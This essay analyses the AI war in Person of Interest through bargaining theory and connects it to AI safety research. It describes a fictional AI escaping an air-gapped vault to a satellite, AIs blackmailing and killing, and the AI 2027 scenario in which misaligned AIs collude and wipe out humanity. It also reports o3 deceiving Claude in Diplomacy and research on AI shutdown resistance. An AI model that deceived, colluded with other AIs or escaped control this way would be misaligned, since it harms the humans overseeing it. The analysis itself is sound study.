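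Samaritan used strangers too, on a scale the Machine could not match. When it spotted Root on a subway train in "B.S.O.D.", it sent notifications to other passengers' phones calling her an enemy combatant, and several passengers attacked her, according to TVLine's *Person Of Interest Final Season Premiere Recap*. Samaritan could lose any number of these helpers, but the Machine had five regulars, and it lost one of them, Shaw, on the day it used its other great strength, fast planning.

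### The stock exchange mission

After talks between the two systems fail, Samaritan sets off a crash on Wall Street ("The Cold War"). In "If-Then-Else", Finch, Root, Reese and Fusco enter the basement of the New York Stock Exchange to install software that will stop it. The crash is a trap, and Samaritan's gunmen pin them down in a break room.

Shaw is on a subway train, trying to get a security code the others need, when a man named Gary reveals that he is wearing a bomb. Person of Interest Wiki's *If-Then-Else* says Gary has the code, while other summaries say a stock exchange manager in the same carriage has it. The second version fits better with the wiki's note that a banker on the train urges Shaw to shoot Gary.

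Root asks the Machine for a way out, and it has only seconds to find one. Its main goal is to get its people out alive, and its secondary goal is to stop the crash. Much like a chess program, it starts from the present, picks an action for each person, predicts how everyone else will respond, and follows the sequence to its end. If the end is unacceptable, it discards the sequence and starts again.

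The number of possible sequences grows very quickly, reaching a million with ten choices at each of six steps. The on-screen labels run past 800,000, and the episode shows three options.

| Option | What the team does | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| 336,742 | Finch and Root go to the server room, Reese and Fusco to the lift controls | Shaw shoots Gary and never gets the code. Samaritan's gunmen kill Finch and capture the others. The market collapses. |
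| 506,738 | The two pairs swap tasks | Shaw shoots Gary again. Reese shuts Fusco in a cupboard and dies setting off a grenade. Root also dies. The market collapses. |
| 833,333 | All four go to the server room and then the lift, while Shaw talks Gary out of using the bomb | The software works. The team has a 2.07 per cent chance of surviving the fight for the lift. |

The Machine rejects the first two simulations mainly because of who dies in them. It needs Finch to run it, Root to speak for it and Reese to fight, so it expects Samaritan to take over the world if it loses them. By the third simulation it is short of time and predicts only the kind of remark each person will make, so Root delivers a "funny yet insightful retort". The joke works because the Machine has watched these people for years and can predict them from very little.

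The Machine then tells the team to carry out option 833,333. They install the software and the market recovers. Gunmen trap them on the way to the lift until Shaw arrives with explosives. The search had found the best plan available to four people, but adding Shaw raises their estimated chance of survival from about 2 per cent to 22.48 per cent.

Then the lift fails to move, and the override button is on the far side of the room. Shaw kisses Root, pushes her back into the lift and runs to press the button. Martine shoots Shaw several times as the doors close. The other four escape, and two episodes later the series reveals that Greer is holding Shaw prisoner ("M.I.A.").

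The episode cuts between the gunfight and 2003, when Finch was teaching the Machine chess in a park. The rule that every life counts equally comes from those lessons, in which he told it that "Real people are not pieces". In the basement, the Machine comes close to breaking that rule when it rejects plans partly because it needs particular people, though it is hard to see how it could plan a rescue otherwise. Shaw chose to sacrifice herself without an order from the Machine.

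The Machine's rapid planning gave it an enormous edge over the gunmen in the corridor. Its edge over Samaritan was probably small, since another ASI could presumably plan as quickly, and Samaritan had chosen the place and had more people there.

### A briefcase and 300 games consoles

The Machine seems to have planned for the loss of the grid well in advance. In "Blunt", it sent Root to Caleb Phipps, a former pupil of Finch's who now ran a software company. Gizmodo treats this and Root's acquisition of a nearly indestructible briefcase as early steps in the escape. When Finch and Root later broke into the company to steal a compression algorithm Caleb had written, he recognised his old teacher and gave it to them, along with some high-capacity memory chips ("YHWH").

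At the Brooklyn substation, Reese held off Decima's gunmen while Finch and Root copied the Machine's core onto the chips. The chips could hold only its *core heuristics*, the basic rules from which someone could rebuild it. In this form it could neither process data nor communicate. A last power surge destroyed the substation's computers just after the team had disconnected the briefcase holding the chips.

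The copy was fragile because it was stored in RAM, a computer's working memory, and ordinary RAM loses its contents when the power stops. The briefcase therefore needed a working battery, but the escape had damaged the one it had. Back in the subway station, Finch connected the briefcase to an improvised power supply. The Machine began to unpack itself onto his workstation, which was far too small. He tried to unplug it and caused an explosion that knocked him out and started a fire ("B.S.O.D.").

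Finch thought the Machine was dead, but Root correctly suggested that a backup battery might still hold some charge. She and Reese had brought back 300 PlayStation 3 consoles from a hacker who had tried to sell her to Samaritan. Finch wired the consoles into a single computer, and Reese cooled it with liquid nitrogen. The idea has a real precedent in the supercomputer that the United States Air Force built in 2010 from more than 1,700 of the same consoles.

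After the Machine restarted, it misidentified faces, so Reese and Finch stole 64 graphics processors to give it more power. When it rebooted, it had lost its sense of time, so everything it had ever recorded seemed to be happening now ("SNAFU"). It relived Finch's 42 attempts to shut down its early versions, Root's killings and Reese's work for the CIA. It therefore classed all three people as threats and sent an assassin after Reese.

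The Machine's rules had survived in the briefcase, but it was applying them without context. It could not tell old killings from present ones, so it treated reformed killers as threats. Finch repaired it by showing it pictures of people the group had saved and explaining how, ending with Grace's rescue from Greer. This gave the Machine an order of events again, and it restored Finch, Reese and Root to their old roles.

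Finch also stopped erasing the Machine's memory every night and let the group question it directly, according to Person of Interest Wiki. Even with the stolen processors, the Machine was far smaller than when it had filled the grid.

### Ten billion defeats

In "ShotSeeker" Finch tried to measure how far the Machine was behind Samaritan. The group had captured some of Samaritan's malware in "Truth Be Told", and he used it to build a small working copy of Samaritan on a laptop physically disconnected from outside networks. He put the laptop in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, along with a second laptop running a small copy of the Machine. He then connected the two by cable and let them fight simulated battles, hoping to learn a strategy that would work against the real Samaritan.

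Early on, Samaritan's copy led six to nothing. By the end of the episode, the Machine's copy had lost every one of more than ten billion battles. TVmaze's *ShotSeeker Recap* attributes the ten billion defeats to the Machine, though it earlier says that the Samaritan copy keeps losing, which must be a slip. TV Tropes quotes Finch's conclusion: "I'm afraid we're fighting a war we can't win."

Chance cannot explain ten billion straight defeats. If the Machine's copy had an independent probability *p* of winning each battle, the probability of it winning none of *n* battles would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After ten billion defeats, one can be 95 per cent confident that the copy's chance of winning any such battle was below about three in ten billion.

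That bound applies only to battles of the kind Finch simulated. He had put both copies on laptops, so Samaritan's data centres and feeds cannot account for its victories. The cause probably lay in the code, and the most likely candidate is the Machine's restraint. But the experiment left out nearly everything that had kept the Machine alive. Its copy had no human allies, no hiding place and no blind spot to shield it. Finch had also built Samaritan's copy from captured malware, which may not have been a faithful model of the whole system. In the finale, the Machine's copy wins the last fight between copies of the two systems.

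Root wanted Finch to rewrite the Machine so that it could defend itself better. He refused because he did not want to encourage aggression in an ASI, and he thought the Machine was intelligent enough to change its own code if it saw the need. *Person of Interest 5x05* sides with Finch and cites "SNAFU", in which a confused Machine had just tried to kill Reese. That is a good reason to be careful with the real Machine, but a weak reason not to alter the small copy, which fought a rival billions of times in days inside a sealed cage. Finch could have given the copy more freedom and seen whether it won, and what else it did. None of the summaries mentions such a test.

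### Would the same protections work against another enemy?

In 1883 the Dutch-born cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. The Machine's defences can also be usefully sorted by whether they would still work once Samaritan knew about them.

The blind spot worked because Samaritan trusted its own servers and because Root reached the data centre before Samaritan was running and able to stop her. She could not have repeated the trick later. The blind spot survived Greer's guess that it existed, but finding the seven servers would have exposed every cover at once. Other systems that rely on databases may have similar flaws, but a weaker party cannot count on finding one in time.

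Hiding in the grid is more widely useful, since almost anyone can look for a place where the enemy does not search. But it failed as soon as Samaritan learned the location, because Samaritan was willing to black out much of the country to reach one target. An enemy that cared about the people who relied on the same power would have had to send teams to the boxes, and the Machine's dispersal would have helped much more.

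The remaining methods work even if the enemy makes no mistakes. Any weaker party can keep its circle small, plan carefully and store a copy of whatever it must not lose. Samaritan knew that the Machine had agents and could plan, but this knowledge alone did not defeat either defence. However, a small group can hardly replace anyone, planning cannot add fighters, and a stored copy can do nothing until someone finds it a computer and repairs it. If Samaritan had found the subway station during the first days of the Machine's repair, it would have faced a Machine that could not tell its friends from its enemies.

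## Why did the two systems fight and not settle?

Both systems had reason to settle. Midway through the fourth season, the Machine admitted to Samaritan that it could not win, while Samaritan was using people and money to hunt an enemy it could not find. They negotiated three times, but only the second attempt produced a deal, and that deal nearly destroyed the Machine.

### A conversation in a school

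Samaritan asked for the first meeting ("The Cold War"). Its operative Jeremy Lambert passed on the message "Samaritan says hello" through a street camera, and Samaritan then ran New York for a day as it thought a city should run. Trains ran on time, police found long-wanted criminals, and crime stopped. Samaritan achieved some of this by killing. When Reese went to stop Rachel Farrow from murdering her abusive husband, he found Lambert assuring her that her husband had already died of an insulin overdose.

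The Machine did not answer, so Samaritan caused a day of chaos in the city. It blocked the group's attempts to save people and leaked the names of people in witness protection. In the church standoff that followed, according to TVLine's *Person Of Interest Recap*, Root caught Lambert, Martine put a gun to Root's head, and Reese aimed at Martine from the rafters. Nobody fired, and Root got the address of a school outside the city.

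When the two systems talked, Root spoke for the Machine and a boy named Gabriel Hayward spoke for Samaritan. "Our cold war worked well at first," Samaritan said through him (Person of Interest Wiki, *List of Episodes with a Title Drop*). According to Gizmodo, Samaritan also recalled learning, as soon as it became aware, that the Machine had tried to kill it. This presumably refers to Congressman McCourt's number ("Death Benefit"). The Machine replied that it had a moral code and Samaritan did not. Samaritan answered that it had seen that code waver.

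The Machine and Samaritan agreed that they needed people. Samaritan argued that people generate the information both systems depend on, so it had no wish to wipe humanity out. But the two disagreed about who should be in charge. Samaritan said that humans "need structure, lest they wind up destroying themselves" (Person of Interest Wiki, *The Cold War*), while the Machine thought the world belonged to the people in it.

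Samaritan set its terms by asking the Machine, "Will you give your life to save your human agents?" The Machine refused, saying that its people shared its beliefs, and Samaritan replied, "So be it." Samaritan's terms left the Machine no way to survive, and the Machine made no counteroffer.

The meeting may not have been meant to reach a settlement. Samaritan said it wanted to see inside the mind of "a fallen god" so that it could learn from the Machine's mistakes. The A.V. Club reads the episode, from the peaceful day to the stock market crash that closes it, as Samaritan's argument for why it deserved to rule.

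### Two lives for one location

The second negotiation began with a phone call from Shaw, whom the group believed was dead ("Asylum"). Root wanted the Machine to tell her where Shaw was. When it would not, she walked along the edge of a skyscraper's roof with her eyes closed and said they were playing chicken.

In the usual version of that game, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel, because only the other driver can then prevent the crash. Root's closed eyes had the same effect. The Machine gave her an address, which showed that it would give up a secret to save one of its people.

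The address was a psychiatric hospital that Samaritan used as a base. Root arrived as Shaw was leaving in a Samaritan car, and Greer's men captured Root and Finch. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *Episode 421*, Greer told Root that her ear implant held the Machine's location. He said surgeons would cut it out, leaving her with brain damage but able to dress and feed herself. Martine offered to kill Finch first, and Root broke Martine's neck.

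Greer then made what he called Samaritan's final offer, to spare the two prisoners in return for the Machine's location. Root shouted to the Machine to refuse and find new people, since Finch had been right that they were all interchangeable. The power failed, and a message from the Machine appeared on a screen. SpoilerTV's *Asylum & YHWH* review (2015) quotes the message, which told Finch that he was wrong about this and that the Machine had failed to save Shaw, and added, "I WILL NOT FAIL TO SAVE YOU NOW". Greer ordered his men to release both prisoners.

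The Machine had now done what it refused to do in the school. Samaritan had earlier made a general threat against people who accepted the danger, but now Greer had Root and Finch in a room with a surgeon. The Machine had also lost Shaw in the meantime, on the stock exchange mission. It also gave up less than it seemed to. If Greer was right about the implant, the Machine would have lost its secret within hours even if it had refused, along with Root and probably Finch.

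It is harder to explain why Greer kept his word. He could have taken the location and killed them anyway, and the Machine couldn't have stopped him. Perhaps Samaritan cared more about a reputation for honest dealing than about killing two people without a Machine. Person of Interest Wiki says Samaritan tends to negotiate with rivals. But the bargain covered only that exchange. Samaritan sent all its assets after the Machine at once and attacked it through the electrical grid ("YHWH").

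### An invitation to share the world

By the third negotiation, the Machine's side was still the weaker one, but it had a weapon. In ".exe", Finch broke into the NSA's headquarters at Fort Meade and loaded ICE-9, a virus that would destroy both systems. Samaritan's men caught him when he only had to speak a password to activate it, and they took him to Greer.

Greer told Finch that Samaritan did not want the only other being of its kind to die. In TVmaze's *exe Recap*, he warns that the Great Filter is coming, meaning whatever barrier keeps nearly all life from becoming a lasting civilisation. He said Samaritan was building an ark to get humanity past it and wanted the Machine as a companion. TV Tropes' *Recap / Person Of Interest S 05 E 12* treats this as a change of mind by Samaritan. That reading fits Samaritan's earlier threats better than Greer's suggestion that it had never wanted the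 Machine dead. The summaries mention no terms for a settlement, and Greer apparently did not explain who would decide if the two systems disagreed, or what would happen to Finch's friends.

Finch refused to cede control, saying that nobody could ever know whether Samaritan cared about human lives. Greer had actually wanted to find out whether the Machine knew the password. He reasoned that if Finch would never cede control, Finch would never have trusted the Machine with it, so Finch's death would stop the virus. Samaritan sealed the room and removed the oxygen, with Greer still inside and willing to die. Greer suffocated, but the Machine gave Finch the code for the door.

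Samaritan then made its own appeal on a computer screen. It warned Finch that he would kill his creation, and when he said he knew, it told him, "The Machine can serve a greater purpose." Finch answered that the Machine was already serving its purpose, to protect and save humanity, and then spoke the password.

### Fearon's puzzle

In his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War", the political scientist James Fearon asked what stops states from settling their disputes without war. War kills people and destroys wealth, so both sides could have been better off if they had agreed on the same result beforehand. Leaders who understand this should be able to find such an agreement.

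An example with invented numbers shows how both systems could do better by settling than by fighting. Suppose that control of the world's future is worth 1 and that the two systems can divide it in any proportion. If they fight, Samaritan has a 0.7 chance of winning everything, the Machine has a 0.3 chance, and each side loses 0.05 to the war. On average, fighting leaves Samaritan with 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65 and the Machine with 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25. If they instead agree that Samaritan takes 0.70 and the Machine 0.30, each gets 0.05 more than it would by fighting. Any split that gives Samaritan between 0.65 and 0.75 leaves neither side worse off than war would.

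Fearon found three reasons why rational opponents might still miss this range. One is *private information*: each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a motive to exaggerate. Suppose Samaritan is unsure whether the Machine is weak, as above, or strong enough to win half the time. A strong Machine expects 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 from war and will reject anything less. Samaritan can demand 0.55, which either kind of Machine would accept, or 0.75, which only a weak Machine would accept. A strong one would fight, and Samaritan would then get 0.45 on average.

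If *q* is the probability that the Machine is weak, the bolder demand is worth 0.75*q* + 0.45(1 − *q*), which is more than 0.55 whenever *q* is above one third. A perfectly rational Samaritan would then risk a war that neither side wants. The Machine could not remove the risk by announcing its strength, because a weak Machine would make the same announcement.

Another reason is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal would suit both sides but one cannot trust the other to keep it. Suppose both know that Samaritan's chance of winning will rise from 0.7 to 0.9 as it builds more data centres.

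| | Now | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Samaritan's chance of winning | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Samaritan's average result from war | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| The Machine's average result from war | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Samaritan's share in a deal that beats war for both | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.95 |

Samaritan may promise today never to take more than 0.70, but later it can demand 0.95, and the Machine will gain nothing by refusing. If Samaritan cannot bind itself, the Machine should expect to end up with 0.05 if it accepts the promise, compared with 0.25 if it fights at once. It therefore fights, although a binding promise would have been better for both.

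Samaritan could try to compensate the Machine in advance. Let *w* be the fraction of the total value that lies in the period before Samaritan's power grows. Even if Samaritan gave the Machine all of that, the Machine would end up with *w* + 0.05(1 − *w*), which reaches 0.25 only if *w* is at least about 0.21. Early concessions therefore work poorly when most of the value lies far in the future, as it would for a system that expects to govern humanity for centuries.

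Fearon's remaining reason is *indivisible stakes*, such as a throne that two claimants cannot split. He doubted that this explains many wars, because opponents can usually settle by adding a payment, taking turns or drawing lots.

### Which reason fits the war?

Private information cannot account for the failure of the talks at the school, because both systems agreed about who would win. Samaritan's two days of demonstrations had settled that, if it was ever in doubt. Samaritan did not know the Machine's location, but the Machine could not prove its strength by revealing it, because its strength depended on staying hidden.

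Hidden information did more damage at Fort Meade. Greer died because he believed that only Finch could release the virus, but the Machine had known the password all along. If Samaritan had known this, it would have understood that killing Finch could not make it safe. Its only hope would then have been to make an offer that the Machine's side might accept, which it probably could not have done.

The two systems fought mainly because Samaritan could not credibly promise to leave the Machine alone. Samaritan had a standing mandate to eliminate threats to its own survival, and its power was growing, so any promise to tolerate a rival would have become easier to break each month. Greer, who carried the offers, boasted to Finch that he could not control Samaritan, which meant nobody could hold it to its word.

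The virus briefly reversed the balance of power and made the problem worse. With the virus loaded, Samaritan faced destruction and had every reason to promise a lot. But to accept its offer, Finch would have had to give up the virus, which was the only reason Samaritan was offering anything. Samaritan would then have regained its advantage at once, and the Machine's expected share would have fallen back towards 0.05.

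Samaritan had its own reasons to distrust the Machine. It believed the Machine had tried to kill it at birth, and the Machine could have grown stronger if left in peace. In Fearon's model, the weaker side strikes before its position gets worse, but the Machine did not. Its team had that chance with McCourt, and Finch refused for moral reasons that the model leaves out. After Samaritan came online, the Machine mostly hid.

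Finch thought two unelected rulers would be no better for human self-government than one, so Greer's offer gave him nothing he wanted. The two systems could have divided the stakes, at least on paper. Samaritan could have taken terrorism and the Machine murder, or each could have had its own cities. The government had already divided the work years earlier, when it kept the relevant numbers and left the irrelevant ones to Finch.

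The puzzle assumes that those who choose war expect to lose something they value by fighting. The A.V. Club noted that Samaritan did nothing to prevent the deaths of its own agents in "Asylum". If Samaritan loses nothing it values in war, the range of acceptable deals in the example shrinks from 0.65–0.75 to 0.70–0.75. Finch had come to prefer a world with neither system. Suppose he valued that world at 0.8. Since Samaritan faced destruction, even a deal that left it only 0.1 would have been better for both. Such a deal might have confined Samaritan to forecasting storms, but Finch had no way to enforce that limit, so the commitment problem would have remained.

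The writers also had a reason to make the talks fail. Nolan told Give Me My Remote in April 2015 that they were fascinated by "intelligences competing against one another", and a treaty in the season's tenth episode would have ended that competition.

### When advanced AIs would fight

Jesse Clifton has applied Fearon's theory to AI. He is a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent suffering on a very large scale and sees conflict between powerful AIs as one of its main worries. He set out a research agenda on the subject in 2020, and in 2022 he wrote *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) with Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni.

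Very capable AIs might avoid war because they could be better than governments at proving what they know and binding themselves to promises. Clifton and his colleagues accept this as a real possibility, but one reason they give not to rely on it is that an AI able to make credible promises might still end up in a war. For instance, two AIs might each bind themselves to an unreasonable demand before learning that the other had done the same. Daniel Kokotajlo called this a commitment race in a 2019 essay. It is like a game of chicken in which both drivers have thrown out their steering wheels, and greater speed or skill at making commitments could make it more likely.

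Second, a conflict that is terrible for people may not seem bad to the AIs. An AI might care little about the damage, or it might have developed something like spite and value a rival's loss for its own sake. Better bargaining skills would not help in that case, because the AI would not want a deal.

Samaritan fits the second reason better than the first. It wasn't spiteful, and at the end it claimed to want company, but almost all the harm from the war it fought fell on others. To prevent this, a system's makers would have to settle what it cares about before it becomes powerful, and Claypool and Greer both left that undecided.

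### Peace at humanity's expense

A settlement between rival AIs can also be dangerous. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes one. An American company and a Chinese one each build a superintelligence, and the two countries come close to war. In one of the scenario's two endings, neither AI shares its makers' goals. The AIs negotiate a treaty under which both countries replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, running on chips that can run nothing else. People welcome Consensus-1 as a guarantee of peace, but it serves the aims of the two AIs that designed it, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

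In the other ending, the American AI is loyal to the people who control it, and the Chinese AI betrays its government in return for a share of space's resources.

Consensus-1 is a clever answer to the commitment problem. Two parties who cannot trust each other's promises can build a third whose goals match the deal, then gradually hand it their power. Neither can break the agreement later because neither still exists as a separate power. Greer's companionship would have been a looser arrangement that Samaritan could have ended at any time.

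The scenario assumes, without showing, that such a successor is possible and that each superintelligence could check that the other had hidden nothing in the design. Still, it helps explain why people in the series were better off when the talks failed. If the Machine had cared more about its own survival than about people, it might well have accepted Greer's offer. Humanity would then have faced two allied systems with no defender.

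### Language models in crisis games

Researchers have begun to test how current AI systems behave in such situations. In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, in which three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn a model announced an intended action and then chose one, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Accidents sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen.

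The models played 21 games with 329 turns in total. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. No model surrendered or chose to give an opponent what it wanted, although some reduced the violence for a time. All-out nuclear war was rare.

These results deserve caution because there were only twenty-one games, the models' only information about each crisis came from their prompts, and destroying an imaginary city had no consequences for them. A crisis game also encourages behaviour common in the thrillers and strategy books in the models' training data.

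*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros, bears more directly on commitment. It used the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Repeating the game gives players a reason to cooperate, since a betrayed partner can retaliate. The researchers collected about 32,000 decisions and varied the chance that each round would be the last. When the game was likely to end soon, Google's Gemini model almost stopped cooperating, which is the best strategy in theory. OpenAI's model kept cooperating and lost heavily to players that took advantage of it.

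Models have also used false promises against one another. In June 2025 Alex Duffy of the media company Every described matches of *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players form alliances they are free to betray. In one match OpenAI's o3 persuaded Claude Opus 4 to abandon an ally by promising a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow. o3 then eliminated Claude and won. Greer similarly offered Finch an attractive partnership with no mechanism to guarantee it.

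AI negotiations seem to go better when agreements are guaranteed. In 2025, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held well over 100,000 negotiations with one another over ordinary matters such as sales and rentals. Friendly agents did better overall than unfriendly ones, while domineering agents tended to claim more of the value. An agreement was final as soon as both agents accepted it, so neither had to fear a broken promise. Fearon's theory would predict this difference from Payne's crises, but the models, instructions and stakes also differed, so the comparison proves little.

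### Could they have read each other's code?

Unlike human negotiators, programs can in principle read each other. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in a 2004 paper, "Program Equilibrium", that this can let two players cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it moves. Suppose one player's program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise betrays. The second player can do no better than submit the same program, so both cooperate, even with no future rounds and no court to punish a cheat.

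With this trick, one extra space in either program would make them betray each other. Mihaly Barasz and colleagues found a more reliable version in 2014. Their program searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs can cooperate even if their code differs.

DiGiovanni and Clifton later extended the idea to secrets. In their model, an agent can agree to reveal what it knows on the condition that the other agent's program will not use the information against it. The Machine had no such protection. Its location was the one fact it could not safely disclose, and when it finally did, Samaritan attacked.

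Language models can already play such games in a simple form. Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner had models write programs that could read their opponents' programs, and reported in 2025 that the models produced both cooperative and deceptive strategies.

The Machine and Samaritan would have had trouble verifying each other's promises. Neither could easily prove that the code it showed was the code running on its scattered computers. Samaritan could also rewrite itself, as it had on the day Claypool made it work, so an inspection would be out of date after the next change. Finch could hardly have learned from his small copy of Samaritan ("ShotSeeker") which promises the full system would keep.

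The programs in these theorems are a few lines long, but the behaviour of today's AI models depends on billions of learned numbers that even their developers can only partly interpret. A rival could read every number in such a model and still not know whether it would honour a treaty.

The Machine had one advantage as a negotiator. Finch's rules made it hard for the Machine to act badly, so its promises were more believable. Samaritan seems to have understood this, since it argued at the school that the Machine's moral code had wavered.

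Counting computers might have served the two systems better than reading code. Arms-control inspectors count a government's missiles rather than judge its sincerity, so the other side can see whether the balance of power is shifting. In the worked example, the deal collapses because Samaritan's chance of winning rises from 0.7 to 0.9. If inspectors could have limited its data centres and kept that chance at 0.7, the Machine could have accepted a share of 0.30 without trusting Samaritan's intentions. But a count must cover both sides, and the Machine could not have let anyone count the boxes it ran on without revealing where they were.

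## How did the ICE-9 virus end the war, and could anything like it work?

ICE-9 destroyed both systems wherever it could reach them, but it did not win the war alone. Samaritan had hidden a backup where the virus couldn't reach it, and one version of that backup escaped to a satellite. A copy of the Machine followed it there and destroyed it ("return 0").

### Root's death

After Finch's visit to the café exposed him, the Machine sent his number to his own team ("The Day the World Went Away"). Greer's men still caught him, and Greer meant to force him to work on Samaritan. Root and Shaw rescued him. As Root drove him away, Jeff Blackwell, a new Samaritan recruit, fired at the car from a rooftop, and she put herself in the way of the bullet. Police stopped the car at a roadblock and arrested Finch on a treason charge dating from 1974. They took Root to a hospital, where she died.

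Earlier that day, Root had told Finch that she had given the Machine a self-defence program that would work only if he activated it. The summaries never show him activating it, but the program matters to the argument about how the war ended.

Two years earlier, Finch had refused to let his friends kill a congressman to stop Samaritan. Now, under questioning, he said he was done with the principles he had lived by and would kill Samaritan. A payphone rang as he was being taken to his cell, and the Machine spoke to him in Root's voice. He asked for its help, and it cut the power to the jail, letting him and all the other inmates escape. Reese and Shaw then understood that Finch's number had come up both because Samaritan wanted to kill him and because he was about to do violence himself.

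### Stealing the virus

ICE-9 belonged to the American military. Its name recalls Kurt Vonnegut's 1963 novel *Cat's Cradle*, in which one crystal of ice-nine freezes all the water it touches. Finch followed a man with access to the base that held the virus. The Machine disabled the base's security force, and Finch walked in and took the virus. When a guard caught him, the Machine blackmailed the guard into letting him go ("Synecdoche").

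Reese, Shaw and Fusco were in Washington during the theft, where they met a second team working for the Machine. Plageman told TVLine's *Person Of Interest Bosses Spill Series Finale Secrets* (2016) that viewers could now imagine operatives around the world. The Machine had evidently built a larger organisation than Finch knew about, though it was still tiny compared with Samaritan's.

The virus could destroy a system once it arrived, but Finch still needed a way to spread it. He broke into the house of a hacker, Richard Barnett, and took a *propagation module*, the part of a virus that carries it from one computer to the next. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, Barnett had sold the module to Russia's security service, which used it to plant spyware on American technology firms. Finch threatened to tell the FBI about the sale. He then set the virus to start only when someone spoke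 the password "Dashwood".

Nolan told TVLine that the writers had been considering a doomsday virus for several seasons, and that it was the "nuclear" option because it would also destroy the Machine and damage the world economy. That explains well enough why Finch waited so long to use it, but not why Samaritan, which had access to every government camera and a mandate to protect itself, left the virus where one man could steal it.

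### The password at Fort Meade

To get into the NSA's headquarters, Finch and the Machine kidnapped a NATO intelligence official, Emile Bertrand ("`.exe`"). Finch drove through the gate as Bertrand's chauffeur, drugged him and took his identity. The Machine had already replaced Bertrand's eye scan in the security records with Finch's. It could not help much after that, because the building blocked radio signals. Finch loaded the virus onto the agency's internal network just before Samaritan's men caught him.

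The Machine had planned for losing contact with Finch. It sent Reese and Shaw one of Greer's aliases, the coordinates of Fort Meade and the location of a wireless modem in the evidence room. They got in dressed as military police and plugged the modem into a military data line. This reconnected the Machine in time for it to flash the door code in Morse on Finch's phone, which saved him from suffocating beside Greer.

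Finch had the virus in place but hesitated because it would also kill the Machine. The Machine showed him a simulated world in which it had never existed and nobody opposed Samaritan. It also told him that it could have imitated his voice and spoken the password, but had left the choice to him. Finch said the password, and Samaritan's screens began to fail.

The Machine therefore helped arrange its own destruction and let a human decide on it. Researchers worry about the opposite behavior in real systems. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) cites recent findings of deception and resistance to shutdown in AI systems as reasons to plan for incidents in which people lose control.

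### The copy in the gold vault

ICE-9 spread around the world, and both systems began to fail. Samaritan used its remaining time to attack. Its agents dug up Root's body for her ear implant, which led them to the team and the subway station. It tipped off the police that Reese was a wanted vigilante, and it paid officers to take him and Fusco to the river and shoot them. Snipers hired by the Machine killed the officers first. These killings seem to conflict with Finch's rule that all lives have equal value, but none of the summaries mentions him objecting.

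At the station, Shaw gave Finch a copy of the Machine's core code, which the Machine had asked her to make. Finch realised it was a backup and told the others that Samaritan had one too, on air-gapped servers in the gold vault of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

A virus that spreads over networks cannot reach a computer that has no connection to one, and Samaritan had deliberately kept a copy of itself on such a computer. In June 2017 the NotPetya virus wiped out the computers of the shipping company Maersk. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported that Maersk rebuilt its network from a single server in Ghana, which had survived by luck because a power cut had knocked it offline.

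Someone therefore had to carry the virus to the backup. Finch told a guard that his briefcase held a nuclear bomb wired to his heartbeat, and the guard evacuated the building. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *Episode 513*, the supposed heart monitor was a fitness tracker. Finch and Reese used knockout gas on the guards below, and the Machine opened the vault. While Finch connected to the servers, Samaritan's agents attacked, and one shot him in the side.

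As the virus took hold, Samaritan sent out compressed versions of itself. Finch intercepted and infected each one until one got past him. Summaries differ on how it escaped an air-gapped system. According to Person of Interest Wiki, the copy escaped through Finch's laptop, while according to TVmaze's *return 0 Recap*, it transmitted over fibre-optic lines. The laptop is the better explanation, since servers already wired to a fibre line would not be air-gapped. If so, Finch himself gave Samaritan a way out, because he had to connect a computer to the servers to infect them and a cable carries data both ways.

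### Two rooftops

The escaped version of Samaritan went to a building in Midtown Manhattan and used the antenna on its roof to reach a Russian satellite. It could wait there until people had cleared the virus from the world's computers, then come back. The Machine told Finch to send its own copy up from the same antenna when the satellite passed overhead in 18 minutes. Samaritan had taken over a Navy ship and would fire a cruise missile at the antenna, so whoever went to the roof would probably die.

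Finch locked Reese in the vault and set off alone, bleeding. In Times Square, Samaritan filled the advertising screens with pictures of people destroying one another and asked whether the decision was Finch's to make. Finch said it was not, but that he was making it anyway.

Meanwhile, Shaw and Fusco fought to keep the original Machine running. They blew open a sealed tunnel and drove the team's subway carriage out of the station, with the Machine's computers on board and Blackwell hanging on to the carriage. Their escape gave the Machine a little more time to guide the two men above ground.

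The Machine guided Finch to the wrong roof. Reese was on the building across the street with the real briefcase, because he and the Machine had agreed long before that he would die in Finch's place if necessary. The summaries do not cover how he left the vault, though the Machine controlled its door. Reese transmitted the copy and held off Samaritan's agents until the upload finished. They shot him, and the missile killed everyone on the roof.

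| System | Where it was | What destroyed it |
|---|---|---|
| Samaritan itself | Data centres on the network | ICE-9, released at Fort Meade |
| Samaritan's backup | Air-gapped servers in the vault | ICE-9, loaded by Finch |
| Versions sent from the vault | In transit | ICE-9, loaded by Finch, except for one |
| The last version | The satellite | The Machine's copy |
| The original Machine | The subway carriage | ICE-9 |
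| The Machine's copy | The briefcase, then the satellite | Nothing; it returned to the subway station |

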